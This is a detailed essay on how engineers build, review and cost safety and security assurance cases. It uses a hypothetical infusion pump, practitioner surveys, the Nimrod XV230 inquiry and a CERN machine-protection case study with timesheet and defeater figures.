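Tests won't necessarily reveal the omission, because engineers usually measure test coverage against the written requirements. If the pump has 200 written requirements and a test for each, the report will show 100% coverage, even if another five requirements should have been on the list. Participants at two of the companies in Mohamad's study named test coverage as a measure of the quality of their evidence. It is useful for checking that a team has finished its planned tests, but a poor measure of whether those were the right tests.

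Suppose a test engineer runs sugar syrup through the pump, notices the low reading and reports it in the bug tracker as a minor fault. The company now has the fact in writing, but the entry doesn't mention overdoses or G3, so whoever writes the case has no reason to look for it. Mohamad and colleagues found that companies produced plenty of material that could support a security claim, including code reviews, incident logs and training records, without recognising it as evidence. Their participants wanted software that could predict which records matter for security. Some of the practitioners who answered Castellanos Ardila and Gallina also found it hard to determine what they should supply as evidence.

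Mohamad's team thinks evidence needs special attention because companies may otherwise fail to identify and keep it. The car maker's quality expert disagreed, and wanted security evidence to go through the quality process the company already had. A checkbox in the existing bug tracker might satisfy both. The engineer who enters the syrup test would tick "may affect safety", and the safety team would read every ticked entry.

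### Evidence in many places, with several owners or none

The case author also has to know where to find the evidence. Two of the six companies in Mohamad's study kept security evidence in a central tool, while the other four left it in each project's or team's own systems, such as version control, wikis and bug trackers. Central storage makes it easier to reuse evidence and control access to it, but participants at large companies considered it very hard to achieve. A participant at the truck maker also pointed out that a central collection of security evidence is attractive to attackers.

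Storing evidence in many places is easier for the people who produce it but makes it harder to collect. To defend one function of a vehicle, an author may need records from several electronic modules and a remote server, each with its own access rights. Participants suggested leaving the evidence where it is and building an index that links to it. The index would contain only what people added to it, so an unlabelled bug report would still be missing.

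The trace links between records have similar problems. 39% of Almendra's respondents said their projects usually managed both the records and the links in a single tool. Another 13% kept the links in the certification documents, and 10% recovered them only when they produced the final documentation. The last group would have to work out, perhaps two years later, which test was meant to support which requirement.

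Almendra built a program called ARCADE that reads requirements, hazards and tests from an issue tracker such as Jira, looks for inconsistencies and missing links, and generates fragments of an assurance case. In trials on two public project datasets, it identified gaps in the links. Like other tools of this kind, it can't find a hazard that nobody has entered in the tracker.

Even if the author finds the syrup test, it may not be clear who has to act on it. Mohamad and colleagues identify five jobs: creating evidence, owning it, collecting it, maintaining it and governing the whole process. Developers created and maintained most of the evidence. Its owner varied more, and could be a product owner, responsible for what a team delivers, or a risk owner, responsible for one identified risk. The two roles could overlap. For the pump, the product owner might assume that the risk owner for overdoses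 is dealing with the low reading, while the risk owner has never opened the bug tracker. Some companies had security officers who requested evidence from the teams. At the truck maker, lawyers also collected evidence when someone sued.

These findings concern security. Companies have had more practice with safety, so their safety evidence may be in better order. But a 2015 survey by Nair and colleagues of 52 practitioners in 15 countries suggests that managing safety evidence also took a lot of manual work. People usually checked by hand whether the evidence was complete and what a change would affect, a finding that Mohamad and colleagues cite. Test and verification results were among the most common kinds of evidence, along with requirements and design specifications. These records are also the most likely to leave out the thick drugs if nobody wrote a requirement for them. Practitioners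 often relied on checklists and expert judgment to assess the evidence, and a good expert might well ask about thick drugs. The survey is more than ten years old, so companies may have automated some of these checks since.

### What practitioners recommend and what supports it

The most popular advice is to start the case early and update it often. The 13 companies in Stålhane and Myklebust's study recommended this, as did seven of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed. The reasoning is strong, because a design is cheaper to change before anyone has built it, but the evidence from projects is much weaker. Almendra found 16 papers, published between 1999 and 2018, that proposed ways to develop a case alongside the system. Only six of the studies took place in industry, and many of the papers offered an invented scenario or a single case study. None discussed concrete measures of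 success, numerical or qualitative, so nobody can compare the methods with each other or with writing the case at the end.

Such a comparison would be difficult but possible. Researchers could follow a dozen projects at one company and record when engineers found each missing piece of evidence and how much it cost to supply. If early cases work as practitioners expect, engineers who start them early should find more of the gaps before the design is fixed. The researchers would have to allow for the possibility that better-run projects also start their cases earlier.

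A team can update the case often without updating all of it. It could revisit the claims at each design review and whenever it accepts a change request, while it can still act on what it finds. Stålhane and Myklebust also recommend regular meetings between the people who write the case, the developers and the safety department. They warn against overdoing the work, either by overloading developers with extra testing for the case or by using the case as a "garbage can" for every concern anyone has raised.

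Stålhane and Myklebust consider it crucial that the technical disciplines own the content of the case, though they don't say how many companies agreed. For the pump, the sensor engineers would be responsible for the claims about the sensor, and a safety engineer for how the claims fit together. The sensor engineers are the most likely to have heard about the syrup test, but including it would make their work look worse, so this arrangement still needs a reviewer from outside the team. Mohamad and colleagues favour specialised roles for owning, collecting and governing evidence, in support of the development teams. Both recommendations can be followed if engineers own the technical content and a specialist makes sure that every item has a named owner.

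Companies can use supplier contracts to settle which evidence they will receive, in what form and for how long. The truck maker already set requirements for particular technologies and functions and asked suppliers for evidence that they had met them. It also audited suppliers and analysed risks jointly with their development teams. Participants valued this, but Mohamad's team didn't measure whether it uncovered more problems than reading the suppliers' reports would have. A joint analysis at least lets the sensor supplier's engineers ask what kinds of drugs the pump will deliver.

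Stålhane and Myklebust also advise companies to involve the assessor as early as possible, and consider it good practice to submit the safety plan to the assessor before the final case. In Doss and Kelly's survey, 22 of the 31 respondents agreed that projects should have regular contact with the regulator or whoever accepts the system. One reason for this contact is that assessors sometimes interpret things differently, as practitioners told Castellanos Ardila and Gallina, so a company that guesses what its assessor will want may run the wrong tests.

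Early contact also carries a risk, because an assessor who has helped shape an argument for two years may find it hard to reject. A company can reduce this risk by asking narrower questions, such as whether a test with three named drugs would adequately cover thick fluids, and leaving the assessor free to judge the results.

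## Why writing and judging an argument takes scarce experience

Once the author of an assurance case has the evidence, they have to turn it into an argument, and somebody else has to decide whether to believe that argument. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues ranked the special skills this takes third among their challenges, although the notation gave them little trouble.

### A correct diagram of a bad argument

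In the infusion pump case, G4 is the claim that a wrongly entered dose does not lead to a dangerous infusion. The evidence for it is tests of the dose limits (Sn4) and a usability study with nurses (Sn5). Suppose the pump refused every dose above the limit in the tests, and the nurses in the study could program it without help. The diagram follows all the rules of GSN.

Suppose the limit for one drug is 10 milligrams an hour, because a few patients need that much, although most need less than 2. A nurse who means to enter 0.8 misses the decimal point and enters 8. The pump accepts ten times the intended dose, so G4 is false even though both reports are accurate.

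A more experienced author might have written the argument like this:

| Part of the argument | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A wrongly entered dose does not lead to a dangerous infusion | The pump refuses or questions any dose above the drug's usual range, and a wrong dose within that range does no serious harm before the next routine check |
| Reasoning | None | An overdose must be above the limit, between the usual range and the limit, or within the usual range |
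| Above 10 mg an hour | Tests of the limit | The same tests, and a pharmacist's review of the limit itself |
| From 2 to 10 mg an hour | Nothing | Tests of a new warning on the screen, and a study of whether nurses correct planted errors |
| Up to 2 mg an hour | Nothing | A doctor's assessment of the harm a wrong dose could do before the next check |

The repaired argument needs a warning that the original pump didn't have, so improving the argument also improved the design. To write the repaired argument, the author had to know three things that people don't learn from the GSN standard: people misplace decimal points, hospitals set limits for their most unusual patients, and a study of whether nurses can use a screen doesn't measure whether they notice mistakes.

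Judging the repaired version also takes experience. If 27 of the 30 nurses in the new study corrected the planted error, an assessor has to decide whether that is enough. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the share of all nurses who would correct it could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. An assessor who has worked in a hospital might also ask whether nurses will still read the warning when they see it twenty times a shift, or dismiss it by reflex, as some train drivers do with the buzzer.

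Reviewers usually know less about the product than its developers do. According to Yu and colleagues, authors may forget this and leave out background that a reviewer needs. For example, the person writing the pump's assurance case may not explain how a hospital sets its limits, and a reviewer who doesn't know may assume that 10 milligrams is safe for everyone.

### Why freedom makes omissions easy

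An unanswered question on a checklist leaves a visible gap, but a missing branch in an assurance case does not, because the author decides which questions to include. The weak version of G4 looks complete even though it has no box for misplaced decimal points.

Authors also know the conclusion before they start, since the top goal of every safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An author who has two favourable reports will easily think of an argument that needs only those two. There may also be commercial pressure. Twelve of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed gave compliance with standards, regulations or contracts as a reason for preparing a case. A company that can't sell its product without a case has little incentive to keep looking for problems.

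In a 2026 dissertation, Diemert gives the 2006 crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of a fatal accident in which confirmation bias may have played a part.

A fixed structure would make omissions easier to see, but like a checklist, it would cover only the problems its authors foresaw. Nine of the 19 practitioners used checklists alongside assurance cases, mostly to find topics that a case had missed. Some checklists came from standards such as UL 4600 and others from the practitioners' own experience. A checklist for pumps could easily include decimal point errors, because people have long made them when writing down doses.

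### How 19 practitioners judge a case

Diemert's team emailed 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 of them. They had worked in systems assurance for an average of 16 years, although four had five years or less. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them. The most common industry was automotive, with nine participants, followed by defence with six. Thirteen participants were in North America.

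Two analysts separately labelled each passage of the transcripts and then met to discuss their differences. Their average agreement on the detailed labels rose from 57% before the meetings to 97% afterwards. The second figure is high partly because the analysts had just persuaded each other, but the counts include only labels that both accepted.

All 19 participants had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case. One said the best way was an open discussion between the authors and several reviewers, while another thought the profession relied too much on peer review. Reviews differ greatly in how much work they involve. Five participants described checking step by step whether the lower claims in the argument support the one above. They contrasted this with reviews that check spelling, notation and style, which the weak version of G4 would pass.

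Twelve participants had used defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubt. One participant's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of its product before it tried defeaters. On its first attempt, it found about 25 new problems, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and a fresh review of another kind might have found some of the same problems.

The participants also had three practical difficulties with defeaters:

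- They don't know when to stop. An engineer who goes through a list of components and asks how each could fail has finished at the end of the list, but there is no list of all possible doubts.
- They don't know whether to leave a defeater in the case after answering it. It records useful work, but a reader who is new to the method may take it as a sign of weakness.
- They can often reword a defeater as an ordinary claim, or a claim as a defeater.

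The third difficulty matters most when somebody counts defeaters. One proposed measure of confidence, written x|y, gives the number of defeaters answered (x) out of the total (y). A pump case with nine of its ten defeaters answered scores 9|10. If the author rewords twenty well-supported claims as answered defeaters, the score rises to 29|30, although nobody has learned anything new about the pump.

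*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) also reports that practitioners struggle to find defeaters systematically. Without a structured approach, the search depends on the reviewers' expertise, is open to the confirmation bias it should correct, and can become superficial. The paper derives categories of defeaters from published research. Working through them would give reviewers a systematic search with a clear end, but they could still miss a doubt that fits none of the categories.

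### What people dislike about numbers

Only two of the 19 participants had used a numerical method for assessing confidence on a real system. One was positive about such methods, and the other's opinion was unclear. Thirteen participants had a negative opinion, but none of them clearly reported using such a method on a real system, so their opinions are mostly about methods they had read about or tried on small examples. They could still be right, because people can see that a calculation requires hundreds of guesses without finishing it.

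The interviewers asked why practitioners might not use a method for assessing confidence, whether numerical or not. Participants gave these reasons:

| Barrier | Participants |
|---|---|
| Extra work | 13 |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 |
| Difficulty interpreting the results | 10 |
| Subjectivity | 9 |
| Doubt that the assessment itself is trustworthy | 9 |
| Immature methods | 8 |
| Safety culture | 7 |
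| Limited adoption of assurance cases | 6 |

These are barriers to assessing confidence, so the table can't be read as a ranking of the obstacles to writing a case.

To see where the extra work comes from, take a case with 500 nodes, of which 250 are leaves at the bottom and 250 are parents above them. One method uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which treats uncertainty as separate from both belief and disbelief. It needs four numbers for each leaf and three for each parent:

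250 × 4 + 250 × 3 = 1,750

At two minutes per number, an expert would need about 58 hours, and a second opinion would double the total. Two minutes is also little time to decide how strongly a usability study supports G4.

Small disagreements between experts can greatly change the confidence calculated for a whole case. Suppose the pump maker treats the five items of evidence as independent, needs all of them to be sound, and multiplies an expert's confidence in each to score the case. An expert who gives every item 0.95 gets 0.77 for the whole case, while one who gives every item 0.90 gets 0.59. The score also falls as items are added, so a case with 250 items at 0.99 each gets 0.08, which would suggest that almost no large system is safe. Published methods are more sophisticated, but they can also distort the result by multiplying fractions, and researchers have tried other kinds of logic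 to avoid this distortion.

A numerical score is also hard to use. Diemert's team asks what to do with a score of 0.82, and whether 0.87 would be good enough to release the product. One participant expected a regulator to ask how the company had proved its percentage. Others thought a baseless number was worse than none, because managers are used to trusting numbers in engineering. The team also cites Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the published examples for several scoring methods and had little success or found the results implausible.

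The one participant who liked numerical assessment found that experts give better answers when they correct an initial figure than when they start without one. Correcting a figure is probably easier for them, though they may stay too close to it. Diemert's dissertation instead proposes a language called Certus, in which people describe their belief in words such as "very high" and software combines the descriptions. This avoids false precision, but two experts may still mean different things by "very high".

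Despite these complaints, 17 of the 19 said assessing confidence, by whatever method, had helped past projects. Eight wanted to make it mandatory and another eight would recommend it. Many of those who didn't want it to be mandatory held back because no method except review is widely recognised. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, but only six had used them to help decide whether to deploy it.

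### Why experience spreads slowly

Beginners see few real assurance cases, because these contain trade secrets and describe the risks that remain in the product. The descriptions of those risks are probably the most instructive part, since they show where an experienced author decided the argument was good enough. A company that agreed to publish its case would probably remove these descriptions first.

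One of Diemert's participants said that standard university courses in systems and software engineering typically don't cover assurance cases. This is only one person's observation, but it is consistent with the complaints of the 12 participants about guidance and training for assessing confidence. Another participant blamed the standards for requiring a case without explaining how to assess confidence in it. Some guidance exists, such as SCSC's, but the researchers found that practitioners often don't know about it, and for some methods the only guide is the original research paper.

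There is also no single method to teach. Diemert's dissertation explains that an organisation usually has to choose its own combination of notations and procedures, unless its industry has already settled on one. An engineer who moves from a railway company to a pump maker may therefore have to learn a new method as well as a new product.

Authors also get little feedback. A hospital pump with a badly argued assurance case may run for ten years without an accident, either because the design is good or because the hospital is lucky. The assessor's comments may be the only criticism an author ever receives, and an author may finish only a few cases in a decade.

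In 2008, three years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish car companies. According to Diemert's team, the engineers' concerns already included whether practitioners were competent to prepare safety cases.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, has a similar problem. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 29 people in industry and academia. Nineteen said that the need for a lot of expertise hinders adoption, and 12 mentioned the tools' steep learning curve. A computer can check a formal proof, unlike an assurance case, so people who verify software at least find out quickly when a step is wrong.

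### Safety work in general also depends on experts

Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed safety practitioners in 2017; 124 responded and 93 of them completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated expert opinion, experience from earlier safety projects, and reports of accidents and incidents as the most valuable sources of knowledge for safety decisions, and recommendations from management as the least valuable. At least half rated project experience "very high".

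Inexperienced safety engineers and mistakes in hazard analysis were among the problems that respondents most often said had a high negative impact on safety work. About four in five agreed that senior practitioners outperform junior ones. Most also agreed that juniors learn from seniors, but only 46% agreed that they learn from accident reports.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi point out two dangers in relying on people and memory. An organisation that depends on one expert has a problem if that expert is wrong or leaves, and a team that reuses conclusions from an earlier project may fail to update them. For example, if the pump maker's senior engineer remembers that nurses always noticed the warning on the previous model, the company may skip the new study even though the warning is now smaller.

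The survey measures practitioners' beliefs, and experienced people have an obvious reason to value experience. It also relates only indirectly to assurance cases, since just five respondents listed notations such as GSN among the methods they knew. Still, an assurance case depends on experts at least as much as the hazard analysis and safety decisions it describes.

Adversarial thinking, which means deliberately looking for ways things could go wrong, is directly relevant to defeaters. When asked whether it improves hazard analysis, 61% of practitioners agreed, 5% disagreed and the remaining third were neutral. They seem open to the idea but less sure of it than of the value of experience.

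### What the workforce figures count

The people Cheng interviewed gave their impression that experienced staff are scarce. Measuring a shortage would require counting the posts employers can't fill, or comparing the number of qualified people with the number of jobs.

Britain's nuclear industry, which needs safety cases, publishes detailed workforce data. Cogent Skills' *Nuclear Workforce Assessment* (2025) counts 96,000 workers in civil and defence nuclear in 2024, up from 83,000 a year earlier, although 43% of the increase came from sites that had not reported before. Employers expect to need 120,000 by 2030, which is 25% more than in 2024.

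The assessment includes "Safety Case Preparation" as a job title but gives no separate figure for it. The job is part of a broad group called Operations, which also includes fuel processing, waste management, electrical engineers and others. Forecast demand for this group is below the current workforce in every year, which Cogent Skills suggests may mean an excess of staff. This doesn't show that there are too many safety case authors, because a surplus in another job, such as fuel processing, could easily hide a shortage of them.

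Of the new recruits, 7,615 already had experience and only 1,151, or 13%, were apprentices or graduate trainees. Employers therefore mostly hire experienced people instead of training new ones. The assessment doesn't record how many recruits came from elsewhere in the nuclear industry, so some companies may be hiring experienced people from each other. Workers aged 60 and over were also the most likely to leave. A fifth of them left during the year, compared with 5% to 9% in most other age groups.

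Another forecast, from the Engineering Construction Industry Training Board, is that the nuclear construction workforce will grow from 35,900 in 2025 to more than 46,000 by 2030. But World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear workforce on the rise* lists steel erectors, electrical technicians and welders among the workers most in demand, and these workers don't write safety cases.

Official statements are more pessimistic but less precise. In a policy paper, the UK government admits that it isn't training enough skilled workers for its nuclear ambitions. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the industry often has an ageing workforce and struggles to replace its expertise. FE Week's *nuclear needs people power* describes a mid-career gap and attributes it to reduced recruitment of young people in the past. If that is right, the gap could be especially serious for safety cases, because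 people in mid-career have had time to write several and could teach for another twenty years.

These sources make a shortage of experienced safety case authors in the British nuclear industry plausible, but they don't measure it. Cogent Skills wants future assessments to cover specialist roles that are hard to fill. Even the average time a vacancy for a safety case author stays open would be more useful than another total for the whole industry.

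### Different reviewers, reading separately

Practitioners usually advise involving more kinds of people. A developer told Cheng's team that a diverse group, especially one with people who are not software developers, should discuss the case and reach agreement. For the pump, the group might include a pharmacist, a maintenance technician and a nurse, who would probably spot the decimal point problem within minutes.

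Reviewers who discuss a case before reading it separately may miss flaws that one of them would have noticed alone. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If they read the case separately and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 78% (1 − 0.6³). If they read it together and two of them follow the lead of the most senior, the chance may stay close to 40%. Independence is more realistic when the reviewers have different backgrounds, because three software engineers may all miss the same clinical problem.

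*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends separate first readings for this reason. The case concerned an AI system, but the advice on review applies more widely. The organisers should match the team's expertise to the case and make sure everyone knows the relevant standards and regulations. A new team should practise on a smaller case and compare its findings with the original team's. In the first review, each member should check the sources the case cites and try to build a case against it.

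Reviewers from outside the company have less reason to want a favourable answer, so they are a good remedy for confirmation bias. They also know the product less well and are expensive, so the company should brief them properly and direct them to the most doubtful steps. In iTest, a method described by Diemert's team, reviewers ask four questions about each step: whether the syntax is proper, whether the premises are acceptable, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified. The weak version of G4 would pass on syntax and premises but fail on reasoning, because its two reports are true but don't establish the claim.

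This still takes experience, but uses it more efficiently. The nurse and the GSN expert don't have to know each other's work, as long as somebody can explain the argument to both.

### Patterns, examples and training

One of Cheng's safety analysts had benefited from argument patterns, the ready-made arguments with blanks described earlier. If an expert turned the repaired version of G4 into a pattern, a beginner at another company would get the three dose ranges and the study with planted errors without having to think of them.

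A beginner might also fill in the pattern without thinking about whether it fits. Suppose the company makes a pump that patients program themselves at home. The beginner can fill in every blank and produce a diagram that looks as professional as the original. The pattern was sound for a hospital, but here it doesn't support its conclusion, because the study tested trained nurses and nobody at home makes a routine check.

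A popular pattern can also spread a mistake. If it leaves out a hazard and twenty manufacturers use it, all twenty cases will have the same gap. An assessor who has already accepted nineteen of them may be less likely to question the twentieth. A company can reduce these risks by having authors explain in their own words why a pattern suits the product and write at least one defeater specific to that product. An author who can't do either probably hasn't understood the pattern.

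Published examples are useful, although they show how somebody handled one system and leave the reader to work out what applies to others. In the interviews on formal verification, six of the 29 participants wanted people to document and publish proofs and their assumptions, and two wanted a collection of techniques. Companies might be more willing to release the assurance case for a product they no longer sell. Readers would learn more from an early draft with the assessor's objections than from the final version alone, since most can't tell from a finished argument which parts were difficult.

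Training could combine all of these. Language models may help draft exercises and comment on answers, but a beginner still needs an experienced person to explain why one objection is serious and another is not. An instructor could take a complete assurance case for a pump, remove the branch about misplaced decimal points, replace the sensor report with one for a different sensor, and ask trainees to find the faults. Trainees would get quick feedback, which real cases rarely provide. If the company ran similar exercises with different faults before and after the course, it would also find out whether the training had worked.

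## How much work a case takes and what it returns

Better tools, an earlier start and more experienced staff would make an assurance case easier to produce, but they wouldn't give a manager a reason to want one. Adoption may be slow simply because the benefits of the work, unlike its cost, aren't visible to the people who pay for it.

The worry about extra work is older than most of the current standards. In *Automotive Safety Case*, Törner and Öhman (2008) asked what car makers might gain from safety cases and what problems might arise. They had access to potential users at three car makers that had not yet introduced the method. They listed 18 reasons for introducing safety cases, including help with design and a definition of acceptable risk, and 21 possible uses. They also raised questions about how to design a case, the competence it would take and the extra workload. In later interviews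 by Diemert and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence.

Besides taking time to write, an assurance case can create risks for the companies involved. A supplier may have to reveal how its component works, and a document full of doubts about a product could help somebody sue its maker. The Swedish truck maker described earlier hoped instead that a security case would help defend it in court. The same document could help either side, depending on whether the company acted on the doubts.

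The participants in 2008 expected some return, but the people who would use a safety case don't usually set the budget. Most interviewees in the studies covered so far were engineers, safety specialists and assessors, and Cheng's list of seven challenges doesn't include cost. So the explanation is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it on the managers it describes.

### When a cheap case looks like the better deal

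A company that needs a case for approval gets something valuable from it even if nobody learns anything about the product. In a simple model, the net return is:

A + p × q × L − C

A is the value of the approval, p is the chance that the product has a serious undiscovered fault, q is the chance that writing the case reveals the fault in time, L is the loss this would avoid, and C is the cost of the case.

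Suppose approval of the infusion pump is worth £2 million and a recall would cost £5 million. A thorough case costs £150,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing a serious fault. A cheap one, assembled from existing reports, costs £40,000 and has a 5% chance. All these figures are invented. The better choice then depends on how likely the manager thinks a fault is:

| Manager's estimate of p | Net return on a thorough case | Net return on a cheap case |
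|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2,100,000 | £1,985,000 |
| 1% | £1,875,000 | £1,962,500 |

The two are equal at about 5%. Below that, a manager who thinks only about money will choose the cheap case, and will probably feel later that the choice was right, because people seldom find anything when they build a cheap case.

The value of approval doesn't affect the comparison as long as the assessor would accept either case. A stricter assessor who rejected the cheap case would change the result, but a better tool might not. Even if it halved the cost of both cases, the manager who puts the risk at 1% would still prefer the cheap one. If this describes many companies, better tools alone will mostly reduce what they spend on paperwork.

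### The Nimrod safety case

The best documented example of a case that became mere paperwork comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot duct. The design flaws that led to the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

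The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

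The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the fatal hazard got past all three organisations. BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer when it handed over the work. The ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

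Haddon-Cave traces much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In the terms of the model, everyone had assumed p was close to zero, so the case could return nothing except a signature. The signatures also let the manufacturer cite its customer's acceptance, and let the customer cite the manufacturer's analysis and an independent adviser's approval.

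In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The ministry accepted the case during a slide presentation.

He thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. Among his dozen criticisms of military safety cases in general were:

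- Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft made the documents long, partly to justify their invoices.
- Authors wrote some cases only to comply with a rule, in a format so mechanical that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of them.
- The cost was out of proportion to the risks.
- Auditors checked that the authors had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the argument was any good.

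Similar complaints had come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001. A railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers, make them much shorter, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the system is safe. The ministry's own engineers could write the argument and the ministry could still pay outsiders to look for flaws in it, as the previous section recommended. The British Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC Issue 3*, now draws on the Nimrod failure in a chapter on common pitfalls.

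The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a company and its customer can spend four years on a case and miss a fatal hazard. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the inquiry examined the case in depth only after a crash. An equally careless case for an aircraft that never caught fire would not have led to an inquiry, and neither would a good case that prevented a fire.

The review also contains an argument for spending more. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. If so, a proper case would have saved 14 lives and an aircraft for perhaps a few hundred thousand pounds more. His conclusion is hypothetical, but the fuel and the hot duct were close together in an unprotected bay, so a competent engineer who looked there would probably have seen the danger.

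### What 92 working days bought at CERN

The most detailed figures on how much work a case takes come from a very different project. Viger and colleagues (online 2025, in print 2026) wrote an assurance case for part of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. Two beams of particles travel in opposite directions around its 27-kilometre tunnel. A stray beam can wreck the equipment, so about 4,000 monitors detect lost particles. If something goes wrong, the machine protection system has to steer both beams out of the ring and into graphite blocks within 400 microseconds.

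The top claim was that this system protects the machine against damage from beam losses. The team divided it into one branch for each of four subsystems: the monitors, the interlock that collects their warnings, the magnets and blocks that remove the beams, and the controllers that distribute settings such as the beam's energy. The team used eliminative argumentation, an extension of GSN in which defeaters have their own symbol. For example, one claim was that the interlock passes on a warning in less than 100 microseconds. A defeater was that damage to the transmission loop might block the warning. The team answered that a damaged loop carries no signal, and the system treats the loss of signal as an order to remove the beams.

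A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consultancy, wrote an assurance case from public documents. They spent two weeks collecting and studying the documents and about seven weeks writing the case. Five other engineers then reviewed it over two weeks. The case had 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 items of evidence. The consultancy considers this medium-sized.

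The published timesheet has four rows:

| Engineer | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Junior A | Creating the case | 28.0 |
| Junior B | Creating the case | 28.0 |
| Senior, full time | Creating the case | 31.4 |
| Senior, part time | Review, verification and validation | 4.5 |
| Total | | 91.9 |

That is about 5.5 nodes per working day (506 / 91.9). The total includes 73 "complete" nodes, which presumably only mark finished branches. Without them, the rate falls to 4.7. At 5.5 nodes a day, the twelve-node pump example would take about two days and a 2,000-node case would take 363, although larger cases probably take longer per node because their branches interact more.

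The authors added, modified or removed nodes 2,543 times, or about five changes for each of the 506 nodes in the finished case. At least 506 of these changes must have been additions. That leaves 2,037, or about four more per node, so most of the editing was revision. Some of the revision was to make the wording consistent. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same thing, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the authors meant something different by each, so the team agreed on a set of terms and rewrote the case.

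### Days missing from the timesheet

The 91.9 days are an incomplete count because the timesheet has no row for the five internal reviewers or for the three senior CERN experts who later checked the case. The paper doesn't give their hours. If each internal reviewer had spent two full days on the case, the total would be about 102 days. If all five had worked on it full time for the two weeks, the total would be about 142 days, 54% more than the recorded figure.

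The timesheet is also hard to match with the text, which assigns one branch to each of four people, because only three rows record time for creating the case. The fourth person may have written their branch during the 4.5 days booked as review, or may not have booked that time at all.

The authors had a head start because the consultancy had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012. But the 91.9 days include time studying the system, which CERN's own engineers wouldn't have needed. The case leaves out the other main danger to the machine, a sudden loss of superconductivity in a magnet. The figure also excludes the work of producing evidence, since the tests and analyses already existed. In a company still developing its product, running a missing test could easily take longer than writing the claim that depends on it.

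Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million they estimate for the protection system, but almost any document would seem a small effort on that scale. The ten years are also calendar time, during which a great many people worked on the machine, while the 91.9 days are the labour of four people. A smaller product is a more useful comparison for most managers. Ten engineers who spend two years developing a pump, at 220 working days a year, work 4,400 days. A case of this size would add about 2% to that, before any new tests. That seems manageable, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the company could do with 92 days of safety work.

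### What the 105 doubts were worth

To measure the return, the team sorted the 105 defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. The CERN experts then checked the list and edited the case directly.

| Category | Before CERN's review | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk, with no adequate answer | 9 | 7 |
| Not explored in the documents | 6 | 3 |
| Some understanding | 24 | 14 |
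| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |

The experts could explain how CERN dealt with five of the fifteen defeaters in the top two rows. The other ten are the study's main result. They are doubts that CERN confirmed as relevant and that the public documents did not detail. The effort comes to about nine working days for each of the ten.

The team also calculated precision and recall, two standard measures for a search. Precision is the share of the things found that were worth finding. Recall is the share of the things worth finding that the search found. The authors had labelled 102 defeaters as relevant, and CERN agreed with all of them:

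precision = 102 / (102 + 0) = 1

CERN's experts also identified six relevant doubts that the authors had missed. Two were defeaters that the authors had dismissed as not relevant, three were nodes that the authors had written as ordinary claims, and one was new:

recall = 102 / (102 + 6) ≈ 0.94

Perfect precision isn't hard to achieve here, because a doubt such as "unless the sensor gives a wrong reading" is relevant to almost any protection system, even if engineers dealt with it years ago. The authors were less reliable when they judged a doubt irrelevant, since CERN disagreed with two of those three decisions.

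The recall figure depends on what three reviewers noticed. If the authors and reviewers all missed another u relevant doubts, the true recall would be 102 / (108 + u). With 20 such doubts it would be 0.80, and with 100 it would be 0.49. Nobody can know u for a real system, so planted faults make a better test. The reviewers may also not have been entirely independent. Three of the paper's eight authors work at CERN and may be the three reviewers. Another three are from the consultancy, which sells this kind of work.

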